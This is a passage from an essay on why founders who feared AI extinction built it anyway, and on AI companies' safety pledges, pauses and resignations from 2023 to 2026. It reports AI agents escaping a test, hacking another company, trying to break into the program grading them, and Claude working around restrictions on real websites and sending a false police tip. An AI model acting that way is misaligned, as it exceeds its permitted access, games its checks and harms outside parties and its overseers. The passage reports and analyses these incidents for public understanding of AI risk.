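Critics see the same history as evidence that the risk argument backfired, by advertising AI's power to people who then started companies. Those founders had also heard arguments against starting them. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares answer readers' questions on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, they recall telling Altman and Musk, before the two co-founded OpenAI, that the idea seemed foolish and likely to increase the danger. They also advised Amodei, before he joined OpenAI, against his push to make AI systems ever larger.

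Yudkowsky and Soares wrote this long afterwards, and they have an interest in having been right. But their account fits the founders' emails, which show that Musk received a similar warning within weeks of OpenAI's launch. So a lack of information is a poor explanation for what these founders did. They knew why AI might be dangerous, and experts had told at least three of them that their particular plans would increase the danger.

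When OpenAI's founders emailed each other about the dangers of AGI, they wrote mostly about who would control it, and only occasionally about whether anyone could. Building AGI first and sharing it widely is a possible solution if the danger is that Hassabis or Page might rule the world, but not if nobody knows how to control AGI, because a well-meaning winner would lose control of it too. Bostrom's book and Yudkowsky's warnings were mainly about losing control. The founders seem to have taken from them an urgent sense of AI's power, but attached it to the fear that the wrong person would control AGI, which gave them a reason to build it themselves.

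This is perhaps the best evidence for the pessimistic view that understanding makes matters worse, but it concerns only a handful of people. Many others read the same book without founding a company. Brockman's remark about everyone dying shows that the founders hadn't forgotten the other danger, and they may have discussed it more in person.

The race to build advanced AI might also have happened without the warnings. In November 2015 Musk wanted to announce $1 billion in funding for OpenAI, because $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were already spending. Facebook had verbally offered one of OpenAI's early researchers about $1.25 million a year. Google and Facebook wanted AI for advertising, search and photographs, and would have kept funding it even without any warnings about extinction.

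People who worried about AGI may have added the goal of building it. In 2010 few respectable researchers admitted to working on AGI. Legg told TIME that he used to bring up AGI and its risks to see how people reacted, because many found the subject "completely bonkers". Thiel was comfortable investing in DeepMind partly because the idea was so unfashionable, according to an online *Book review* of *The Infinity Machine*, a history of the company. A businessman who wanted a quick return would probably have funded something else. People who believed that AGI could transform or end the world were the most likely to take it seriously before it made any money.

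By 2026 even people inside the race were describing the race itself as a danger. Hassabis worries about a "race to the bottom" between laboratories, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026). Stuart Russell, whom Musk's lawyers called as a witness, testified that leaders of AI companies had told him they were in a race they couldn't pull out of, PC Gamer reports. Russell thought the struggle to win was itself a threat to humanity.

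### The claim that the fear was marketing

A more cynical explanation is that the founders never believed the warnings. On this view, a chief executive who says a product might end the world is mostly telling investors that it is powerful and politicians that only responsible companies should be allowed to make it.

OpenAI's early emails are evidence that the founders' fear of AI was not just marketing, because they show founders raising the danger in private at least as often as forgetting it. Seven months before there was a company to promote, Altman emailed Musk about whether humanity could be stopped from building AI. The email was partly a pitch, since Musk was rich and known to be worried, so it can't prove that Altman was sincere. Promotion is a less likely explanation for Musk's stress about DeepMind, which he confided to a colleague who already worked for him, or for Sutskever's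 careful reply about openness.

Altman has sometimes said less about extinction when it might have mattered more. AI Impacts quotes him telling an interviewer in January 2023 that the bad case was "lights out for all of us". Yudkowsky and Soares point out that when he testified before Congress four months later, he listed privacy, children's safety, accuracy, disinformation, cybersecurity and economic effects as areas of concern, but didn't mention what he had called the greatest threat to humanity's existence in 2015. If he had been using fear to impress politicians, he would surely have led with that threat. He did warn that day that AI could go "quite wrong", and two weeks later he signed a one-sentence statement about extinction.

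Yudkowsky and Soares also reply that people with nothing to sell were giving these warnings years before the companies existed, that many independent scientists give them now, and that an executive's motives don't affect how a superhuman machine would behave. These replies are right about the danger itself, but they don't show that any particular founder was sincere. Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to show that, and they think cynicism about AI executives is often justified.

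OpenAI's founders knew that sincere fear could also be useful. Brockman described the moral high ground as "our biggest tool". Altman was delighted that new recruits were turning down DeepMind because it didn't have "do the right thing" on its side. Musk saw a lot of value in having the public root for OpenAI. The company could pay less than Facebook because its staff thought they were protecting the world, so the founders had a reason to keep talking about safety whether or not it influenced their decisions. But Brockman's notes on fundraising in 2018 suggest that investors were attracted by the claim that AGI might arrive within ten years, not by the danger.

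Most likely, therefore, the founders had mixed motives. They were afraid of AI, they wanted to be the ones who built it, and they found that the fear helped them hire people. People with such motives need not be lying, but they can easily accept a weak argument for going ahead, much as the physicists at Los Alamos did when Oppenheimer told them that finishing the bomb would help bring peace.

### Whether these companies sped AI up

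Critics who blame the founders and founders who defend themselves are both guessing what would have happened if the companies had not been founded. When Patel asked Legg about this, Legg said he thought DeepMind had accelerated AI's capabilities, but perhaps only "a bit", since researchers who are about to publish an idea often discover that someone else has just had it too. He said AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a world champion at Go in 2016, had changed some people's minds about AI. But he noted that ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures that had drawn a lot of investment into the field, came from outside DeepMind. As a co-founder of DeepMind, Legg has a reason to prefer this answer, though he openly said it was uncertain.

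One way to estimate how much a single team speeds up AI progress is to look for independent discoveries. If two teams that hadn't seen each other's work reached the same result three months apart, then without the first team the result would have come about three months later. This is much harder to estimate once a result is public, because other teams can copy it. A rival that matches a famous model a year after its release might have needed five years to think of it alone.

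OpenAI's large language models are the most important case. According to the review of *The Infinity Machine*, around 2019 DeepMind underestimated how much AI would improve simply by getting bigger, and so fell behind for a while. If the best-known AGI laboratory wasn't pursuing scale, OpenAI probably did make these models arrive sooner. But Sutskever's emails from 2017 describe Google using a hundred times more computing power than usual on a single problem, and Facebook training one model on 256 processors at once. Other companies had the equipment and were moving in the same direction, so the delay without OpenAI might have been a year or two rather than a decade, though nobody has measured it.

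Hiring records would also help show whether the new companies sped up AI development. Sutskever came to OpenAI from Google, where he would presumably have continued doing AI research. To the extent that the new companies only moved such researchers between laboratories, they added less than their achievements suggest. They added more if they drew in people who would otherwise have been writing trading software, or if they bid up salaries until rivals had to expand. DeepMind made counteroffers within a day of OpenAI's launch in December 2015, but trying to keep staff doesn't show that it sped up its research. To show that a new company made the race faster, researchers would need to find that its rivals' budgets and release dates changed after it appeared by more than existing trends would predict.

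Companies can also speed each other up by sharing research. In July 2017, Sutskever told Musk that DeepMind had used one of OpenAI's published algorithms to teach simulated bodies to run and jump over obstacles. OpenAI had set out to counter DeepMind, but some of its best work was helping DeepMind improve. Karpathy warned about this kind of help six months later.

Whether the founders did harm depends as much on when someone learns to control AI as on how much sooner the companies made it arrive. Suppose that without these companies, AI capable of overpowering people would arrive in 2040 and reliable ways to control it in 2045, leaving five dangerous years. If the companies brought the AI forward to 2030 and the methods of control to 2032, the dangerous period would shrink to two years, even though AI arrived a decade sooner. If they brought the methods forward only to 2040, it would double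 to ten. Historians may eventually work out how much sooner the AI arrived, but that alone wouldn't settle the question. When the methods of control arrive depends partly on how much time and money the companies spend on them.

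## What the AI companies did with their concern, 2023 to 2026

Several founders had planned to leave most of their precautions until AI was powerful enough to need them. AI had become that powerful by the summer of 2026. AI systems were helping to build their successors, and in July some of OpenAI's systems broke out of a test and attacked another company's computers. The companies' conduct in these years shows how many of the postponed precautions they took and what they gave up to take them.

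### Companies that fear extinction and one that doesn't

If accepting the extinction argument makes a company careful, then Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI should act more carefully than a company whose leader dismisses it. The best-known doubter is Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. When an interviewer asked him in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, he answered "more hysterical". In April 2024 he thought nothing companies would build in the next year came close to posing an existential risk, but by July 2025 he wrote that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns".

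The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, grades AI companies in its *AI Safety Index*. For the December 2025 edition, its staff gathered evidence on 35 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, harms from current products, safety frameworks, plans for controlling AI more capable than people, governance, and sharing information. Eight outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in each area. A company's overall score is the average of its grades, with an A worth 4 points, a C worth 2 and an F worth 0.

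| Company | Leader's public view of extinction risk | Score | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Serious | 2.67 | C+ |
| OpenAI | Serious | 2.31 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Serious | 2.08 | C |
| xAI | Serious | 1.17 | D |
| Meta | Mostly dismissive | 1.10 | D |

Three of the four companies with worried leaders scored about a full grade or more above Meta. The exception was xAI, which barely beat Meta even though Musk has warned about AI for as long as any of the other leaders. No company got more than a D for its plans to control AI more capable than people, which is the danger the extinction argument describes.

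The gap between Meta and the top three could also have other causes. Companies get credit in the index for disclosure, so if two companies run the same test of whether their models help with biological weapons and only one publishes the result, the company that publishes will usually score higher. Writing such reports takes staff, and xAI was less than three years old. Researchers who care about safety prefer colleagues who do too, so a company whose founder is worried about AI can hire them more easily, even if the founder never sacrifices anything for safety. Meta's models had fallen behind the best, and a weaker model needs fewer precautions. The institute campaigns for tighter limits on AI, though it leaves the grading to outsiders.

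Above all, most of what the index measures requires little sacrifice from companies. A company can publish a long safety report without delaying the model's release.

Promises are also a poor guide to how worried a company's leader was. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies including Meta and xAI promised governments that they would publish safety frameworks. In its framework, published in February 2025, Meta committed to stop developing a model if it posed a catastrophic risk that the company couldn't reduce. Meta had a sceptical leader but made much the same promise as companies with frightened leaders, probably because governments had asked all of them.

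A proposed law is a better test, because someone who builds AI only because others would be more careless should welcome limits on everyone. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety plans and keep the ability to shut their models down, and would have let the state's attorney general sue them over disasters. Meta, Google and OpenAI opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and then judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Musk supported it. The governor vetoed it. OpenAI argued that the federal government should make such rules instead. That is a reasonable ground for opposing one bill, but OpenAI's leaders had been asking for regulation for years, and SB 1047 was the first serious American attempt to regulate AI.

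### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, that would try to solve the alignment of superintelligent AI within four years. OpenAI promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date". This looked like real caution, because computing power was OpenAI's scarcest resource, and chips the team used couldn't train the next product or run ChatGPT.

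OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured "to date", though people often remember the pledge as a fifth of all its computing power. Suppose OpenAI had secured the equivalent of 100,000 chips by July 2023, and that this total tripled every year. The pledge would cover 20,000 chips, which would be about 2% of the 900,000 OpenAI would have two years later.

OpenAI didn't deliver even that, Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune in May 2024. People familiar with the team told him that its computing budget never came near 20% and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for more. Leike resigned that month. He wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that OpenAI had put "shiny products" ahead of safety. Sutskever left the same week, and OpenAI broke up the team ten months after announcing it.

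OpenAI moved some members of the Superalignment team elsewhere and continued doing alignment research, so it still put some money and chips into that work. But the pledge failed as a costly signal. OpenAI hadn't explained how it would count the 20% of compute it had promised or when it would provide it, and nobody outside the company could check whether it had done so or penalize it if it hadn't. The company got the publicity and the recruits in July 2023, while the compute was due later.

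### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's pledge was more detailed. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 set out AI Safety Levels, modelled on the containment levels biologists use for dangerous germs. If tests showed that a model could, for example, give substantial help to someone making a biological weapon, Anthropic had to meet a stricter standard of security and safeguards before going further. It committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them outpaced its ability to meet the standard. The only exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a catastrophe with its own AI.

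The policy did change Anthropic's behaviour. In May 2025 the company applied the stricter standard to its model Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help with such weapons. Days earlier, though, it had narrowed the security standard so that it no longer covered some attacks by insiders. Anthropic writes the policy itself, so it can relax requirements that become difficult to meet.

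In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) notes that the company removed its pledge to halt development if it failed to control the risks. In the new introduction, Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, this "could result in a world that is less safe", because the least careful developers would then set the pace. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told TIME that it wouldn't help anyone for Anthropic to stop training models. The company instead promised to publish regular risk reports and a list of safety goals, and it separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. It would still consider a delay if it was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

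Anthropic's new reason is the replacement argument, which applied just as well in 2023, when it also had rivals. A promise to pause when safety can't keep up matters only when someone else is tempted to carry on. The company had hoped that rivals and governments would adopt similar rules, so that it wouldn't have to pause alone. When they mostly didn't, it dropped the promise instead of finding out what it would lose by keeping it. In its defence, a pledge that a company has privately decided not to honour is worse than no pledge, because outsiders may rely on it.

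Nine months later Anthropic delayed its next model anyway.

### What made the companies stop in 2026

Quartz (2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and its researcher Marina Favaro called for a way for developers and governments to slow or briefly pause frontier AI together. They were worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors without human help. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* found few specifics in the proposal, which mentioned treaties on intermediate-range missiles as a loose model. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine that the proposal wasn't a genuine call to slow down and that Dario Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead".

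Nothing Anthropic had done by then contradicted him. Then, in July, a large group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, describes them attacking targets unrelated to their task, sacrificing themselves for the group's success, and trying to break into the program that graded them. Anthropic reported break-outs of its own at about the same time. Both companies paused some evaluations, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

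Larger steps followed over the next four months:

| Step | What came before it | What the company gave up |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some reinforcement learning (August) | The attack on Hugging Face | About two weeks of part of its training |
| OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models (20 September to 1 October) | A research model gained limited internet access | Eleven days of its most valuable work |
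| Anthropic suspends live internet access in internal evaluations (October) | Claude took unintended actions on real websites | Some realism in its tests |
| Anthropic postpones training its next model (November) | Faster progress and the summer's incidents | At least six weeks |

Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, is how developers turn a model that predicts text into an agent. OpenAI announced the August pause as part of a wider revision of its safety rules, Axios reported that month. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI's account of the second pause, adds that the company now trains its most capable models without live internet access, and that a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. These changes will outlast the eleven days and probably make some training slower or less useful for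 as long as OpenAI keeps them.

Anthropic's October report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, describes Claude acting on real websites, some run by US government agencies, and in most cases working around a restriction instead of stopping. One model had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police treated the tip as spam but called the two months Anthropic took to find and report it "unacceptable". The company judged the overall impact minimal but still cut off internet access for every internal evaluation.

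The November delay was the biggest sacrifice of the four. Anthropic postponed pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, from November to January, partly to improve its security, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026). It also moved more than 100 staff to safety work. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", as quoted in Constantin's *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026).

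How much a company lost from these delays depends on how close its rivals were. An eleven-day delay uses up about an eighth of a three-month lead, and a six-week delay uses up nearly half. But the company can still use its chips during a delay to serve customers or run safety experiments, which offsets part of the loss.

By the companies' own accounts, none of these steps came from the argument alone. Their leaders had known the argument for a decade or more. Amodei said he was convinced to slow down because AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He had opposed the pause proposed in 2023 because he thought the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones, and he compared such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

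Yet the argument for catastrophic AI risk seems to have shaped how Amodei read the incident. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, and in the experiments on near misses, outcomes like that made people bolder. Amodei warned against this reaction. He argued that a more capable group of agents with the same faults might take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months, and that every company should behave as if the attack had been its own. Someone who had never heard the argument might have seen only a security failure at one firm. If this is right, an argument can have little effect for years and still prepare people to recognise the first small sign that it is true.

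Outside pressure is an alternative explanation that's hard to rule out. The incidents were public and embarrassing, both companies were preparing to sell shares, and politicians had begun proposing bans. A purely selfish company might have paused for those reasons too. It would have had less reason to move over 100 people to safety work, although that also brings good publicity.

Some insiders thought the companies were still doing far too little. *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, a Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post, describes videos in which current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind discuss their fears. They said their labs celebrated people who built new models more than people who urged caution, which would matter a lot if people judge themselves by their peers. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both companies, described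 their idea of pacing as "don't speed up a lot" and said anyone doing something so dangerous should "just slow down". Both OpenAI and Anthropic released new models that September, although OpenAI held back a more powerful one.

In October Amodei defended Anthropic by listing nine decisions that had involved some sacrifice. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they included holding back a model called Mythos for four months and turning away firms under Chinese control. Holding back Mythos is caution in the sense used here. Turning away the firms also cost Anthropic revenue, but it helps the company in the AI race because it keeps its best models away from China, the country it most wants to stay ahead of.

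### A resignation and the replies to it

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who worked on pre-training, resigned from Anthropic after three years there and at OpenAI. His posts on X reached more than 100 million people overnight. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, and accused both of racing towards self-improving superintelligence.

Coxon also tried to explain why people who believe AI could kill everyone keep building it. He thought many people at OpenAI had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He thought Anthropic's staff understood the stakes well, but "they believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves". He called this gamble hubristic and doubted that a private company should take it.

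If Coxon is right, the two companies' staff differ in how well they understand the danger, but the companies respond to it in nearly the same way, and understanding it gave Anthropic a better reason to race. The replacement argument predicts this for a company that thinks it is careful and its rivals are not. Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped justify pushing ahead. In the race model, teams that fear their rivals in this way take fewer precautions.

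He is one witness, though, and he had been at Anthropic for only four months. He also told Mills that he hadn't seen the company compromise safety to beat its competitors, and that he worried about what the pressure would do later. There is better evidence of his sincerity, since he left two months before his Anthropic shares vested, although he kept shares in OpenAI. Earlier researchers who resigned over safety had mostly worked long enough to keep their shares.

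Neither company immediately answered reporters' questions about the resignation, but Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly the next day. "Jacob is correct here," he wrote, and he put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10%. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) also reports his belief that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to find one. Stanciuc saw this as a trap rather than hypocrisy, because everyone involved seemed to believe that the risk was real and that stopping alone would hand the lead to whoever worried least.

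*The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that more senior people in AI companies tend to be more concerned. This is his impression, not a survey finding. The pattern could come from selection, because the people who joined these companies earliest often did so out of concern and now hold the senior jobs. But if he is even roughly right, ignorance among executives isn't what keeps the companies going, and explaining the danger to them again would achieve very little.

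Amodei answered the charge most fully in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He wants Anthropic to make other companies more careful by example, a strategy he calls a race to the top. He denied that this meant "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". When someone turns down a rival's job offer because of a responsible practice at Anthropic, he asks them to tell the rival so, and he has found that the rival then takes more interest in the practice.

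The earlier arithmetic of the replacement argument left out the effect of a newcomer's good example on other companies, because it counted the newcomer's care only if the newcomer led the field. In the first example, a newcomer half as dangerous as its rivals still raised the total risk from 20% to 22%. To offset that increase, its good example would have to cut the other companies' risk from 20% to about 17%. That could have happened, but someone has to show that it did.

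The best evidence for it is the use of embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company with access like an employee's. Amodei committed Anthropic to using them in September, and in October it let in staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can insist on narrow redactions. In mid-November OpenAI announced similar agreements with four organisations, under which it can redact confidential material and ask them to delay publication. OpenAI may have followed Anthropic's example, but it had also just had two serious failures and needed outsiders to vouch for it.

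Amodei admits that the strategy works better for a company in the lead, and that leading speeds up the whole field. He also insists that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. So he rejects Coxon's description of Anthropic's motive but agrees with much of the description of its position. He adds that the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That condition depends on what the company's leaders believe, whereas the 2023 policy tied a pause to tests and written standards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will go well if everyone does their job.

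As Coxon left, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had led safety work at the US government's AI standards centre, responded to much the same facts by joining OpenAI. On 9 September he became a member of its nonprofit's board and of its Safety and Security Committee, which can delay a release. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, put the risk of permanently losing control of AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, and thought most people could die if it happened. He didn't think OpenAI or the rest of the industry was on track to reduce this to an acceptable level. He joined because he believed OpenAI could lower the risk considerably if it chose to, and because developers can do a lot alone, including slowing down.

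By mid-November, Christiano put the risk of an AI takeover in the following year at about 10%. He said the laboratories should stop their work on better algorithms "right now" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). Directors rarely want their own company to stop part of its research, and whether OpenAI does so will be a good test of the committee's power. Christiano asked people to judge OpenAI by conduct that outsiders can verify.

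The government's first response to the week of warnings was dismissive. Asked on 10 September whether he had concerns about extinction, President Trump replied, "No, I don't have any." *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he worried about losing to China, which he thought was about a year behind. A senior Pentagon official dismissed the warnings as a "doom loop". These responses do not show whether either man could have stated the argument, but both had heard its conclusion.

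### Offers to slow down together

Amodei's September essay proposed three steps. First, Anthropic would take on embedded evaluators by itself. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Finally, governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. He thought an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk. Altman and Musk both welcomed the proposal, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026).

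Karpf agreed that a commercial race was dangerous but noted that Anthropic was winning it and was about to go public. The pause proposed in 2023 would have helped Musk catch up, but a company in front can also gain from an agreement if it freezes everyone in their current positions. Amodei presented coordination as a way to get time for safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Because a joint slowdown can preserve that advantage, it is easier for a company to accept than a lone one, and merely offering it is weak evidence of caution. Karpf concluded that the industry shouldn't be policing itself at all.

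On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, as The Next Web described in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. To pass each limit, a company would have to show that its safeguards were good enough, and the limits would change as knowledge improved. The two said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. In 2015 Altman had thought it almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so his position had changed considerably, at least in words.

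An agreement like this needs a number that every company can measure. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = 1 ÷ (the typical probability the model gave to the word that came next)

The typical probability is a geometric mean, which is the product of the probabilities, taken to the root of however many there are. If a model gave the next three words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/64 and its cube root is 1/4. The perplexity is the inverse, 4, which means the model was about as unsure as someone choosing between four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit would set a minimum that companies need permission to go below.

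Jared Kaplan replied for Anthropic four days later, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published the company's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. A company that had reached the floor could keep to the agreement by leaving its model's text prediction unchanged, while using reinforcement learning to make the model much better at hacking or engineering. That would be perverse, because Christiano thinks that training agents to get as much reward as they can might teach them to undermine human control.

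The exchange is still somewhat encouraging. Two fierce competitors were arguing in public about how to measure a limit, and one had released data that a rival could use, which is roughly what the cooperative models predict. But no shared limit existed yet, so neither company had given anything up under one.

Their political spending was more mixed. Brockman was an early donor to Leading the Future, a group launched in 2025 that opposes strict state laws on AI and campaigns against candidates who support them. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that backs candidates who favour regulation. Both donations were large enough to count as costly signals, but they supported opposing policies. Amodei's November essay then proposed a five-part law, including compulsory audits and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, but he still considered a complete pause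 neither feasible nor desirable.

### The antitrust suit

Companies that want to slow down together also face a legal problem. American antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to compete less, because such agreements usually lead to higher prices or worse products. On 18 September, days after Altman and Musk had welcomed Amodei's essay, a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* that the subscribers claimed the leaders' public support for slowing down, which many critics had called empty marketing, amounted to an illegal agreement.

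A good motive may not be much of a defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of professional engineers whose code of ethics stopped members from competing on price. The society argued that cut-price engineering leads to dangerous buildings. The court answered that competitors can't defend an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful, because only the legislature can decide that. Laboratories that agreed to train smaller models because a race is dangerous would be making a similar argument. But companies may lawfully reach the same decision separately, and public statements of opinion are weak proof of a deal. The legal risk lies in the details a real agreement would need, such as who will delay which model and for how long.

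Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety, and his September essay acknowledged that some useful kinds of coordination would need government support. Altman thought safety work didn't need to wait for a waiver. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, put the question to antitrust experts for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but would welcome guidance from regulators. Their caution is understandable, since companies could also use exempt safety talks to discuss prices.

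The lawsuit is an obstacle to agreements between companies, but it doesn't explain why a company failed to slow down on its own. No antitrust law stopped Anthropic from postponing its next model or OpenAI from halting training for eleven days. This is why Irving accused the companies of overplaying how much the problem is purely one of coordination. Antitrust law also doesn't stop a government from imposing a limit on everyone.

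The Trump administration, though dismissive, took a small step in that direction. On 29 September it signed a voluntary accord with leading companies. According to Reuters, the White House said on 3 December that six of them had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The six include Anthropic and OpenAI, but also Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia, whose chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2023 that he had never once worried about the technology.
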